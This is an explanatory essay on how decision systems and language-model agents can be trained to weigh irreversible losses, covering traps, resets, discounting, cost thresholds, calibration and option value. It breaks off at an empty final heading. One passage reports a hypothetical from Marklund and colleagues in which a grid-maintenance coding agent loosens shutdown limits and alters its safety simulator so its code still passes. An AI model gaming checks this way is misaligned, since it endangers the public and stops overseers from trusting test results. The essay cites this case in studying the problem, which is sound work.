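# Training decision systems to weigh irreversible outcomes

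## What makes an outcome irreversible, and why does ordinary training miss it?

A decision system is a trained program that chooses actions. It can be as simple as a classifier that decides whether to flag a bank transfer, or as complex as a language-model agent that runs commands on a computer to carry out a written request. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. Developers usually leave this rule to an optimisation procedure, which adjusts the policy until its average score on their chosen measure of success stops rising.

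Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and actions followed by higher reward become more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the assumption behind this method, called the reward hypothesis. Under this assumption, a designer can express a goal as a reward signal, so that a system seeking the most reward over the long run also pursues the goal. In a maze, a reward of −1 per time step encourages a short route out, and a reward of −10 for hitting an obstacle might discourage collisions.

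Both numbers go into the same sum, so a collision that saves eleven steps is worth having. That trade is reasonable if the collision scratches the paint, but not if it destroys the robot, because a destroyed robot earns no reward in any later maze. An average score does not, by itself, show whether a loss can be repaired.

### Restoration, compensation and final loss

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines an action a as reversible if some other action, a⁻¹, returns the world to exactly the state it was in before. Someone who switches off the wrong light can switch it on again, and an agent that creates a file in the wrong folder can delete it. Other actions are compensable, meaning that a further action can leave things acceptable though not as they were. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window can pay for a new pane, and an agent that books the wrong flight can cancel it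 for a fee. Felling a three-hundred-year-old oak is irreversible because no further action can restore the tree or acceptably make up for its loss, and the same is true when an agent deletes the only copy of a set of records.

Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when compensation is prohibitively expensive. Under the second condition, whether an action is irreversible depends on who has to pay, since a loss that an insurer can easily absorb may bankrupt a small business. Here, an irreversible outcome is a state from which the system and the people it serves cannot return to what they had at any price they could pay.

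Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of software agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its user must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A public message fails the last condition even if its author deletes it within a minute, because its readers still know what it said. Restoring a saved file can itself do damage by erasing edits a colleague has made since. The name of a command ("delete", "send", "close") is therefore a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone.

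### States, actions and traps

The usual mathematical model of decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a starting state, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. In the standard formulation, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also use, the return of one run is

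G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average of G over all the runs that the policy might produce. An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

A trap is a set of bad states that no later action can leave. In symbols, a set T is closed if P(s′ ∈ T | s, a) = 1 for every state s in T and every action a, which matches the definition of a trap state in *TW-CRL* (2025). The states must also be bad, because a goal state where a robot stays put can be closed too. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines "bad" through regret, the difference between the reward a policy collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. In Kosoy's two-state example, an agent collects 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes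 action b, it moves to a second state and collects 0 forever. The regret from that one choice is 1,000 after a thousand steps and a million after a million steps. After an ordinary mistake, the agent can get back to where it was, and the regret from the mistake stops growing.

### Two policies compared

Suppose that policy A earns 1 per step but has a 0.001 chance per step of stopping permanently, while policy B earns 0.9 per step with no risk of stopping. Stopping is a trap as defined above, a single state with reward 0 and no exit. Policy A is still running after n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ. Its expected total over n steps is the sum of the probabilities that it is still running at the start of each step, or (1 − 0.999ⁿ) / 0.001. Policy B's total is 0.9n.

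| Steps in one unbroken run | Expected total, policy A | Total, policy B | Chance that A is still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 215 | 194 | 194 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 900 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.00005 |

If the developers train in episodes of 100 steps, A scores about 95 and B scores 90, so any competent algorithm will choose A. If their customers then run the system for 1,000 steps, A averages about 632 and B scores 900, and nearly two-thirds of the copies of A have stopped by the end. B overtakes A at about 215 steps, and its lead keeps growing because A's expected total can never exceed 1,000, however long the run.

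Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give an example with the same structure in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. A delivery robot can take a direct route through a crowd, worth about 89 points per trip on average, or a safe detour worth 80. Each direct trip carries a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The direct route has the higher average reward per trip, but a robot that always takes it is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

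In both examples, the optimiser correctly finds the policy with the highest score, but the score covers the wrong stretch of time.

### Episodes that start afresh

Training usually divides experience into episodes and resets the environment to its starting condition after each one. In the Atari games that researchers have long used as a benchmark, the software restarts the game when it ends. Some games give the player several lives, and the software's settings determine whether losing one ends the episode. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that two popular software libraries end the episode by default in this case, two others continue it, and the choice can have a large effect on performance.

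With resets, a fatal error loses only the rest of the episode. When policy A stops during a 100-step episode, it loses about 50 steps on average, and the next episode begins with the system in full working order. Over ten such episodes, A scores about 952 in total, against 900 for B. Over the same thousand steps without resets, A scores 632. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes this hidden benefit of resets visible by treating the reset as an action that an algorithm can take and an evaluator can count, but the deployed policy has no such action.

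Safety precautions mean that language-model agents train in environments that reset. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for such models, says developers must train web agents on a copy of the site or a mock back-end, because an agent exploring at random might press a real delete button thousands of times in a night. In the guide's sequence of deployment stages, the agent cannot take an irreversible action until it reaches a live system. This advice is surely right, but it also means that the agent learns its policy where every deletion is temporary. A run that wipes a database may score the same zero as a run that returns a wrong answer, and the next run starts with the database intact.

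*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) is a partial exception. It describes training on phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes, which is too slow to do after every episode. The trainers return the phone to its home screen and let other changes persist, accepting that nobody can revert a social media post from the device. They consider this persistence useful experience for the agent. Their first experiments still include periodic hard resets because the agent would otherwise run out of tasks.

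Learning theory also tends to neglect irreversible outcomes. According to Kosoy, most proofs that a learning algorithm performs well either assume an environment without traps or judge each episode separately, taking the damage from earlier episodes as given. Under the second approach, an algorithm can fall into a trap and still count as having learned well. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

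### A discounted future

Most algorithms also discount future rewards, so removing the resets would not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which mildly encourages the system to act sooner. Over 1,000 steps, the same factor shrinks that reward to about 0.00004, so a disaster that wipes out all rewards after that point barely lowers the discounted total.

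If the two policies can run indefinitely, A has a discounted value of 1 / (1 − 0.999γ) and B has a discounted value of 0.9 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, A's value is 91 and B's is 90, so training still selects A. At γ = 0.999, A's value is 500 and B's is 900, so training selects B. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.9911. If A's chance of stopping were ten times smaller, the switch would happen at about 0.9991.

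A designer would therefore have to know how rare the disaster is before choosing the discount factor that gives it proper weight. More generally, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) explains that every Markov decision process has a critical discount factor above which the optimal policy is also the best in the long run, but that factor depends on the environment's dynamics, which the learner does not know. Setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe makes the standard algorithms unusable. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* similarly concludes that for every planning horizon, some task needs a longer one.

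### Rewards add, survival multiplies

Rewards add up across steps, but the chances of surviving each step multiply. If the chance of a fatal error at step t is h_t, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_n), so a risk that looks negligible at each step can make survival unlikely over many steps.

When the risk is the same at every step, survival has a half-life, as it does for radioactive atoms. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed this model for AI agents on long tasks. It observed that, under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Policy A follows the same pattern, with even odds of reaching step 693 and a four-in-five chance of reaching step 223. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that agents' risk of failure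 per unit of work probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves behind this conclusion cannot show whether he is right. If every task carried a constant risk but some tasks were riskier than others, the pooled curve could look exactly like one with declining risk. Failing a task is also usually recoverable, so these data are weak evidence of how often agents cause final losses. The constant risk of 0.001 in the example is therefore a simplification, but the chance of avoiding a final loss is still the product of the chances of surviving each step. That product stays above zero in the long run only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to remain finite.

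Averages can also mislead when there is no trap. Baumann and colleagues discuss a game in which a player bets all their money on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% per round. Starting from 100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is about 110, but three of the four are losses. Over time, the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% per round, while the average grows because a tiny minority becomes ever richer. An agent trained on this game with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, bet only part of its money and still lost money over time.

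Averaging can cause problems even earlier, in the system's predictions. Some planners rely on a learned model of what will happen next, and a model that minimises squared error predicts the mean of the possible futures. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) calls the consequence the mean trap. In its example, an agent can cross thin ice in 10 steps or go round in 20. Half the time the ice breaks and the agent is stuck until the episode ends at step 50, so crossing takes 30 steps on average and the detour is better. But the model's single prediction lies somewhere between crossing and falling and shows no fall, so the planner chooses the ice. The paper's remedy is to sample several futures and average the time each would take, so that the average includes the time lost to a fall.

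### A large cost, or something else?

That remedy suggests that final losses need no special treatment if training measures the right quantity over the right period. The two policies support this view, since an expected total over 1,000 steps ranks B first without a special rule about stopping. Part of *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) also supports it. Chen computed optimal policies for an agent with ordinary additive rewards and one state of permanent ruin. In one setting, a risky action gained an average of 5.1 per step and a safe one gained 1, but the optimal policy still chose the safe action whenever a single loss could cause ruin. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the environment's rules, learned the same caution.

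Chen also studied declining environments, where every action loses on average. The optimal policy gambled when close to ruin in all 69 configurations, including one with a ruin penalty of 100,000. Ruin was inevitable, so gambling was a rational way to postpone it. The caution seen in growing environments came from the prospect of future earnings, so it disappeared in environments without that prospect.

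If policy A instead earns 2 per step, its expected total over 1,000 steps is about 1,265, against 900 for B. A maximiser with the correct horizon therefore chooses A, despite a 63% chance of stopping for ever. That may be the right decision for a vending machine, but hardly anyone would agree if what stops is a patient's heart. A designer could add a penalty for stopping, and any penalty above about 577 would make B the better choice again. If A earned 3 per step, however, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,577. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas a limit on the probability of stopping applies however large the reward is.

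Skalse and Abate raise a different difficulty. They consider the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which doesn't require the agent to ever actually return. They prove that for any one known environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies as the instruction requires. However, no single reward function does so in every environment. To write the right one, a designer would have to list in advance every state from which return is possible, and nobody knows those states yet in an unfamiliar environment.

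A penalty for irreversible losses can work when someone already knows which losses are irreversible, how likely they are, and how much reward to weigh against them. Methods differ on whether a learned system can treat an irreversible loss as just a large loss or needs to handle it separately.

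## Is it enough to make irreversible errors cost more?

The simplest remedy is to keep ordinary training but give irreversible errors a much larger cost. A designer estimates how bad each kind of error would be, and the system minimises its expected cost. Researchers call this cost asymmetry. People already accept small risks of irreversible loss for ordinary benefits, such as when they drive to work, so in practice they treat such losses as finitely bad.

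A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s strengthens the case. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates its four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if they gave each outcome a number and maximised the average. Those numbers are finite, even for death, so anyone who refuses to put a finite value on an irreversible loss has to give up one of the conditions.

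### From a price to a threshold

Take a software agent that is deciding whether to delete a folder because it looks like a duplicate. Let p be the probability that the folder really is a duplicate. Deleting it when it is not (a false positive) costs c_FP, and keeping it when it is (a false negative) costs c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of deleting is then (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of keeping is p × c_FN. The two are equal at the decision threshold

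p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

and deleting has the lower expected cost whenever p is above it.

If losing the only copy is 99 times as bad as storing a spare, the threshold p* is 0.99. An agent that is 97% sure the folder is a spare should keep it, because deleting it has an expected loss of 2.97 and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.97. At 99.5%, the agent should delete it, because the expected loss is 0.495 for deleting and 0.995 for keeping. If losing the only copy is instead 999 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.999, and an agent that is 99.5% sure should keep the folder, because deleting it now has an expected loss of about 5.

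The formula also works when the irreversible loss comes from holding back. If the loss is 1 for pausing a pump and 999 for missing a failure, the threshold falls to 0.001, so a monitor should pause the pump when it estimates even a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. The number of false alarms among those pauses depends on the base rate of pump failure.

Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is machine learning's standard account of this rule. Multiplying every cost by the same amount changes no decision, so only the ratio matters. Costs can also differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves an honest one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if it is at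 least about 85% likely to be honest, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least about 96% likely to be.

Developers commonly built such costs into training by changing the mix of examples. Elkan showed that for a learner that normally decides at a probability of 0.5, the number of negative examples must be multiplied by p*/(1 − p*), which is 99 for the first folder and 999 for the second. But Elkan also argued that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree classifiers, and recommended learning probabilities from the original data and applying the costs afterwards. This lets an operator change the cost of an error without retraining the classifier.

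### Teaching language models to apply the costs

A language model that reads the costs in a prompt has to estimate the probability and apply the rule itself. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models can learn to do this. They took 200 records from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, and wrote them out as prose. In one, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support whenever the probability of dropout is above 0.091.

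The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then presented the same evidence in a new conversation with one of five cost pairs and one of eight framings, such as an insurance purchase or a bet. This time the model had to state a probability and choose an action. The correct thresholds ranged from 0.091 to 0.909 and never appeared in the prompt.

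A model fails this test if it changes its belief when only the stakes have changed, or if it chooses an action that contradicts the belief it has just stated. Six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters failed in both ways. When asked for a direct answer, each model contradicted its own stated probability in between a quarter and a half of its decisions, and the larger models were barely better. Mentioning payoffs also moved the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than sampling noise could explain.

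The remedy was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that minimises expected cost at that probability. The researchers left out what had happened to the student because they wanted to teach the model to choose an action based on its probability, without changing the probability itself. One set of examples contained only the short answer, and another included the calculation.

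Training on short answers reduced the errors of every model in every condition. The improvement carried over almost completely to five datasets held out of training, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the researchers held out a whole class of framings, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated belief. Training on written-out calculations usually worked better. In familiar framings, it brought three of the models below a 2% error rate, from an already low 5% to 8% when they were only told to reason step by step. In entirely unfamiliar framings, three models did worse after this training than with step-by-step prompting alone. Small models can evidently learn the rule, but they do not always recognise when it applies.

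The experiment's second part removed one or both costs from half of the prompts. In the student's case, a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes replaced the cost of unnecessary support. The threshold can't be calculated without that cost, so the right response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. Before training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of prompts that asked for a direct answer. Training on short answers raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the other five.

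The same models then misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete cases, so Yamin and colleagues divided the work. One trained model checks whether any costs are missing and passes complete cases to another that has learned the calculation. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of responses fully correct. It may be the experiment's most useful result for irreversible actions, because a list of costs is most likely to have gaps where the harm has never happened.

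Larger models have trouble with the rule too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models, all from 2025, almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Their scores rose when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence.

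Part of the difficulty may be turning a penalty into a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave Gemma 3 27B the threshold, and it abstained more often as the threshold rose. Without that instruction, it tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%.

Greater ability does not reliably help. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the questions had no definite answer, so the model should have declined them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 61% for the older GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, against 80% for GPT-5. Its overall score, weighted by penalty, was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Turning on extended reasoning in four models made each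 of them more accurate but less likely to decline. Instructing models to assess the risk before answering substantially improved two of four models and hardly changed the other two.

Lei and colleagues also had to set 15,000 penalties. They asked language models to pick, from groups of four questions, the ones where failure would be most and least serious, then turned the choices into a scale. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. That is respectable agreement about order, but it cannot establish that one error is 999 times as bad as another.

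### Caution and desperation near ruin

A planner can show some caution without an extra penalty for irreversible errors. In one of Chen's growing environments, the planner's position is a whole number and ruin lies at zero. A safe action adds 1. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise. The value of a position is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect to earn from there. Up to position 30, one bad result means ruin, so the planner takes small safe steps until it can survive a loss.

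Chen also measured the ratio of the value the planner loses in a setback to the value it gains in a win. Far from ruin, this ratio settled at about 2.2. When wins and losses were the same size, it was still 2.14 with a 65% chance of winning and 4.34 with an 80% chance. Changing the penalty for ruin did not affect the ratio far from ruin, because the ratio there reflects the earnings that ruin would cut off.

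In one of the declining environments, the safe action subtracts 16 each time, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise. Within 16 of zero, the safe action guarantees immediate ruin, so the planner takes the risky one. A designer cannot prevent this by raising the penalty for ruin. Discounting makes a later ruin count less than an earlier one, and the benefit of each step of delay is proportional to the penalty, so a larger penalty makes the risky action more attractive. The planner would need another option, such as stopping and handing over to somebody else.

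Chen's planner is also given the odds of every action and the exact location of ruin. The Q-learning version had to learn these from 500,000 episodes in which half of its actions were random, and it could continue training after so many ruins only because it was reset.

### High thresholds and thin data

A system outside a simulation has to estimate the probability of a disaster from few examples or none. Its estimates also have to be well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 99.9% certainty are correct 99.9% of the time. Suppose a system reports 0.999 when the true figure is 0.99. With costs of 999 to 1, acting has an expected cost of 9.99 and holding 0.99, so an error of less than one percentage point has made the chosen action about ten times as costly as the alternative.

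Checking calibration at that level takes a lot of evidence. If a system's true accuracy were exactly at the threshold p*, its chance of getting n independent cases right in a row would be (p*)^n. To be 95% confident that the accuracy is higher, a tester must see enough correct answers in a row to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Cost of acting wrongly, if holding wrongly costs 1 | Threshold | Correct cases in a row for 95% confidence |
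|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 32 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 999,999 | 0.999999 | about 3 million |

The run can include only cases where the system was confident enough to act and the tester can find out whether it was right. After a single mistake, the tester must start again with a longer run. In the real world, that mistake may be the irreversible loss the test was meant to prevent.

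The experiment by Yamin and colleagues goes no further than the first row of this table. It also measured whether actions followed from beliefs, but not whether the beliefs were accurate. Even after training on short answers, mentioning payoffs shifted the stated probabilities by 0.02 to 0.12 beyond sampling noise. A shift of that size hardly matters when the threshold is 0.5, but a threshold of 0.999 is only 0.001 away from certainty.

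Wang and colleagues tested ten models on very hard expert questions, with heavy penalties for wrong answers. Applying the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence to decide when they should answer improved all ten scores. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score for never answering, because the models were too confident in too many wrong answers.

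Elkan had already warned that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and popular type, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. These classifiers still tend to rank cases correctly, so Elkan suggested testing different thresholds on real data to find one that works. This is good advice for card fraud, which banks see every day, but it is much less useful for a disaster that has happened only twice, because there are too few cases to test thresholds on.

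A supporter of penalties can fairly reply that the penalty need not be exact. Raising it from 99 to 999 moves the confidence threshold for acting by less than one percentage point, and a system that is 90% sure should hold back either way. The system can also hold back when its estimates are too rough to show whether it meets the threshold. Waiting may bring better evidence, a benefit called option value that the formula leaves out. But a system that holds back whenever its estimates are rough may do so nearly all the time, and decisions about the folders, patients or pumps still have to be made.

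### Infinite costs

If no finite penalty seems large enough, a designer might try an infinite one. Shakerinava and colleagues formalize this idea in an axiom they call Safety First, under which any gamble with even a tiny chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble.

The axiom breaks the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The agent prefers a very good safe outcome to a dull safe one, but adding any chance of disaster to the good outcome reverses that preference. No mixture of the good outcome and disaster is exactly as good as the dull outcome, so no single finite reward can represent these preferences. The agent needs two numbers, its probability of staying safe and its expected reward, and uses the second only to break ties in the first.

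Ties are rare outside small worked examples. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes, with estimated risks of a fatal accident of 1.0 and 1.1 in a billion. It must take the first even if the trip lasts ten times as long, although the difference between the estimates is probably noise. The threshold formula is similarly extreme, because as c_FP grows without limit, p* approaches 1 and the system may act only when it is certain.

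Philosophers have found this problem hard to escape. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Someone could start with a certain good outcome and repeatedly trade it for a slightly less likely but vastly better one. A theory is reckless if it counts every trade as an improvement and prefers the final minute chance of something enormous to the original certain good. If some trade is not an improvement, the theory is timid, because at that point it allows someone to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by denying that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Francis's *Summary* of the paper illustrates timidity with someone who would rather run out of toilet paper than risk being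 hit by a car on the way to the shops.

An infinite penalty for irreversible errors makes a system as timid as possible, since no reward can justify any added risk of one. A finite penalty with unlimited rewards makes it reckless, since a large enough reward outweighs the loss however unlikely the reward is. Capping the rewards prevents this recklessness but makes the system timid again near the cap.

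Some philosophers would ignore risks below a certain probability, under what is called a de minimis rule. But an agent that ignores a one-in-a-million risk a million times has a 63% chance of disaster. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal instead of sufficiently improbable, and replies to three objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson. The dispute is still open, and neither version gives engineers an obvious threshold to use.

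### Worst cases, and losses on both sides

A designer who distrusts small probabilities can avoid using them by having the system choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In the folder example, the worst-case penalty is 999 for deleting and 1 for keeping, so the agent keeps the folder. It also keeps every other folder, including those whose contents it has compared file by file, because evidence that makes an error unlikely without ruling it out doesn't affect the choice. A system that follows this rule never takes an action that could cause an irreversible loss, as long as holding back cannot cause one.

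Increasing the penalty for irreversible errors may not be enough when either choice can lead to one, as is often the case. A doctor may cause a death by treating a patient or fail to prevent one by doing nothing. If both errors carry the same penalty, the probability threshold for treatment is 0.5. Multiplying both penalties by a thousand because the errors are irreversible leaves the threshold at 0.5.

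One response is to treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one, as the medical principle "do no harm" suggests. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) shows that data alone cannot settle how to apply this preference. If 60% of a group of patients survive without a treatment and 70% survive with it, the treatment might save 10% of them and harm nobody, or it might save 40% and kill another 30% who would otherwise have lived. An ordinary trial cannot distinguish these cases, because the survival rates are the same in both and nobody can observe one patient both with and without the treatment.

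If killing a patient counts twice as much as saving one, the net benefit per patient in this example is between +0.10 and −0.20 lives. Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this uncertainty by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against a comparison policy. If the comparison is never treating, the doctor should withhold the treatment, because giving it might do worse by 0.20. Withholding might do worse than always treating by 0.10, so the doctor should give the treatment if that is the comparison. When the comparison is never treating, any weight on killing above about 1.33 rules out the treatment.

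The researchers applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and found that the learned rules varied substantially with the penalties and the comparison policy. In such cases, penalising one error more heavily depends on a moral judgement about acting and not acting, which the designer must make first.

### Harms missing from the price list

In the cases so far, somebody knew which errors to penalise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a very capable agent whose designer cannot write down everything that matters. The designer's true preferences assign a value to every outcome, but the agent maximises a simpler score, the proxy. Both are consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. A list of penalties for bad outcomes is one kind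 of proxy.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first, V₀, is the best average result a policy can achieve with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best average result when a capable agent maximises a score that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes, and so might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, between these two points.

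Their first theorem gives the least information about the true preferences, in bits, that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 / p_att) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the spread of true values when the agent maximises an unrelated score, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The quantity p_att is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming at the easiest outcome to reach could bring it about.

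The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the policy with the highest expected score. It also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which results the environment makes possible, and that the true value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. The required information becomes enormous when good outcomes are rare and any particular one is hard to reach, because the proxy must then identify a long list of safe alternatives in case the first ones are unavailable. With less information, the capable agent ends in catastrophe, even though an agent acting at random would have been safe.

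Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on how many outages occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could penalize either trick after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that a capable agent has too many other tricks for anyone to list them all beforehand.

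Defenders of larger penalties for irreversible errors can reasonably object to the theorem's weakest assumption, that outcomes carry no information about one another. Anyone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that a blackout in the next is bad too. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but still none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay very large, and support this with a special case in which similar outcomes are attainable under exactly the same circumstances.

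The size of the bound also depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p_att is one in a billion, the formula requires about 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes, which is small compared with the data used to train a language model. The prohibitive totals come from assuming that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes.

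The theorem also gives no reason to replace penalties with limits. A designer who limits bad outcomes still has to describe them, and algorithms often enforce such limits with a penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The designer could instead penalize actions, such as changing a safety setting without approval, and the theorem would not cover that objective. But the designer would then need to know which actions are dangerous, which often depends on the circumstances.

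Marklund and colleagues propose two other approaches. One is to limit the agent's capability by keeping its policy close to a harmless starting policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can then produce results better than V₀. However, the proof shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, and a developer would still have to find them. The other approach is to let the objective change while the agent works, so that people can correct the penalties and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In the grid example, an engineer who sees the proposed change to the shutdown limits can penalize it or forbid it. This can prevent a blackout only if the engineer sees the proposal before the agent carries it out.

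## What does waiting to learn more add to the calculation?

The decision threshold treats the choice between acting and holding back as a one-time choice, but it often comes up again. An agent that leaves a folder alone today can still delete it tomorrow, after the folder's owner has answered an email. If the agent deletes the folder today, the answer comes too late to affect the decision.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) builds an economic argument on this asymmetry, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. The standard example is wilderness that somebody may develop. If people preserve it, they can still build there after learning that it has little value, but if they build, they cannot restore it after learning that it was precious. A comparison of expected payoffs that treats today's knowledge as final therefore leaves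 out a disadvantage of building now, which is that people can no longer act on what they learn later. Economists call the value of keeping that ability quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

### A worked example

Suppose an act gains 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise permanently loses 10. Acting now has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than the 0 from never acting. Now suppose the decision-maker can instead give up 1 to wait one period and find out whether the act would succeed. They will act only if it would, so waiting has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

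Before the loss from waiting is subtracted, the decision is worth 6 with the news and 2 without it, so the quasi-option value is 4. After the loss is subtracted, waiting leaves the decision-maker 3 better off than acting at once, which is the option value of keeping the choice open. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although one bounds the other.

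More generally, let the act gain G with probability p and otherwise lose L, and let waiting cost c. Acting now is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and waiting is worth pG − c. Waiting is therefore better than acting whenever

c < (1 − p) × L

The gain G has dropped out because the decision-maker can still collect it after waiting. By waiting, they avoid the expected loss. With L at 10 and c at 1, waiting beats acting when p is below 0.9, and it beats giving up when p is above 0.1. These two cut-offs replace the single threshold of 0.5, and between them the best choice is to find out more.

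### When waiting is worth nothing

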